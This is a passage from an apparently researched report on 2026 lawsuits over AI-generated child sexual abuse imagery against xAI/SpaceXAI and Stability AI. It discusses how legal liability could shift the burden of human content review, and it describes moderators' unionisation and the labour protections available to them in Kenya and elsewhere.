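People shown in generated images have sued developers more readily. In March 2026 three Tennessee teenagers brought a class action against xAI (renamed SpaceXAI that July), alleging that its technology had turned real photographs of them into CSAM. Their lawyers, Lieff Cabraser (2026), said the company had refused to use the industry's standard precautions. In July they added two more victims and a second defendant, Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion.

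One of the new plaintiffs says her stepfather used Grok to make about 7,000 sexual images and videos from a single photograph of her at age 11. She alleges that the company sent NCMEC only one report about her, and Lieff Cabraser say the report contained the original photograph but none of the abusive images. The claims include negligence and defective design. They also rely on Masha's Law, which lets victims of CSAM sue for damages. Stability AI says in Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026) that it has "robust safeguards" and takes safety seriously. SpaceXAI did not comment.

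In August, people whose real abuse appears in images circulating online filed another class action. They allege that xAI trained Grok on those images, according to CyberScoop's *Former sexual abuse victims say Grok used their images, videos*. No court has decided any of these claims, but the plaintiffs have one advantage over reviewers because they don't have to prove that the developer employed them.

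If developers start losing such cases, they may need either more human review or less, depending on what the courts hold them responsible for:

| What developers might have to pay for | How they could respond | Effect on human review |
|---|---|---|
| Making abusive images | Block more requests, or ban nudity and edits of real people | Less, apart from appeals |
| Sending poor reports to NCMEC | Include the images and the user's details | More, by company staff, hotlines or police |
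| Training on CSAM | Match hashes and exclude risky websites | Little, except for new images |
| Releasing a model that anyone can alter | Filter the data better, or keep the weights private | More labelling for the filter, and more checking if the model becomes a service |

Blocking has the largest effect. If Grok had refused to make the stepfather's 7,000 images and videos, nobody would have had to look at them. Viewing them all at 20 seconds each would have taken an investigator about 39 hours. A better report might have exposed an analyst to some of the images but helped police find the stepfather sooner.

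Very large fines also encourage companies to block pictures instead of having people review them. CyberScoop reports that a Minnesota law imposes a $500,000 fine each time an AI tool makes or alters a picture in a sexually explicit way, and that Musk is challenging the law under the First Amendment. If a service made 100 million pictures and one in a million broke the law, the fines would total $50 million. Reviewers would need about 556,000 hours to check every picture before its user saw it, at 20 seconds each, so the company would probably block whole categories or withdraw the feature instead.

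A company that wants to keep selling adult images is more likely to hire reviewers for the doubtful ones. If it has to compensate the people in the pictures but not the staff who check them, extra review will look cheaper than it is, because the company won't be paying for the harm to those staff. The same could happen on social media. In a third Kenyan case against Meta, which Nothias also describes, two Ethiopian researchers and a human rights group blame Facebook for spreading violent hatred during the war in Tigray. Their demands include enough moderators who speak the right languages. Hiring them might well save lives, but it would also mean that more people have to look at the violence.

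### Unions and voluntary standards

In May 2023 more than 150 people who worked on products for Meta, ByteDance and OpenAI formed Africa's first content moderators' union, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Moderators from several countries launched a global union alliance in Nairobi in April 2025.

The alliance's demands in UNI Global Union's *The People Behind the Screens* go well beyond counselling. They include permanent contracts, living wages, protection for migrant workers and continued care for people whose trauma appears later. Elected safety committees would inspect workplaces and enforce the rules. Moderators say vendors manage what visiting clients see, and the committees might help with that. UNI Global Union's *Global content moderators alliance demands Mental Health Protocols in Tech supply chain* (2025) names OpenAI among the companies that should adopt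 these protections throughout their supply chains. But neither these demands nor the Technology Coalition's guidebook binds an AI developer unless the developer puts them into a contract.

International law adds little protection. IHRB's *Content moderation is a new factory floor of exploitation* argues that moderators' conditions breach a 2019 convention on violence and harassment at work from the UN's International Labour Organization. The convention binds only states that have ratified it, and the United States, China and Kenya have not. The Philippines has, so its government has a duty to act, but a reviewer there would still need a national law or contract to use against a company.

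Ngugi (2026) reports in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* that the Oversight Lab, a human rights organisation in Kenya, called in November 2026 for compensation, investigations and tighter national regulation of outsourcing. A court ruling from earlier that year may help workers sooner. Omelo and Nyarianya report in *COTU hails landmark court ruling protecting outsourced workers* that outsourced workers in Kenya can join unions and benefit from the collective agreements at their workplace. Such an agreement could set enforceable limits on quotas or viewing time for data annotators as well as moderators. But a union would first have to win one from an employer whose client can move the work to another country.
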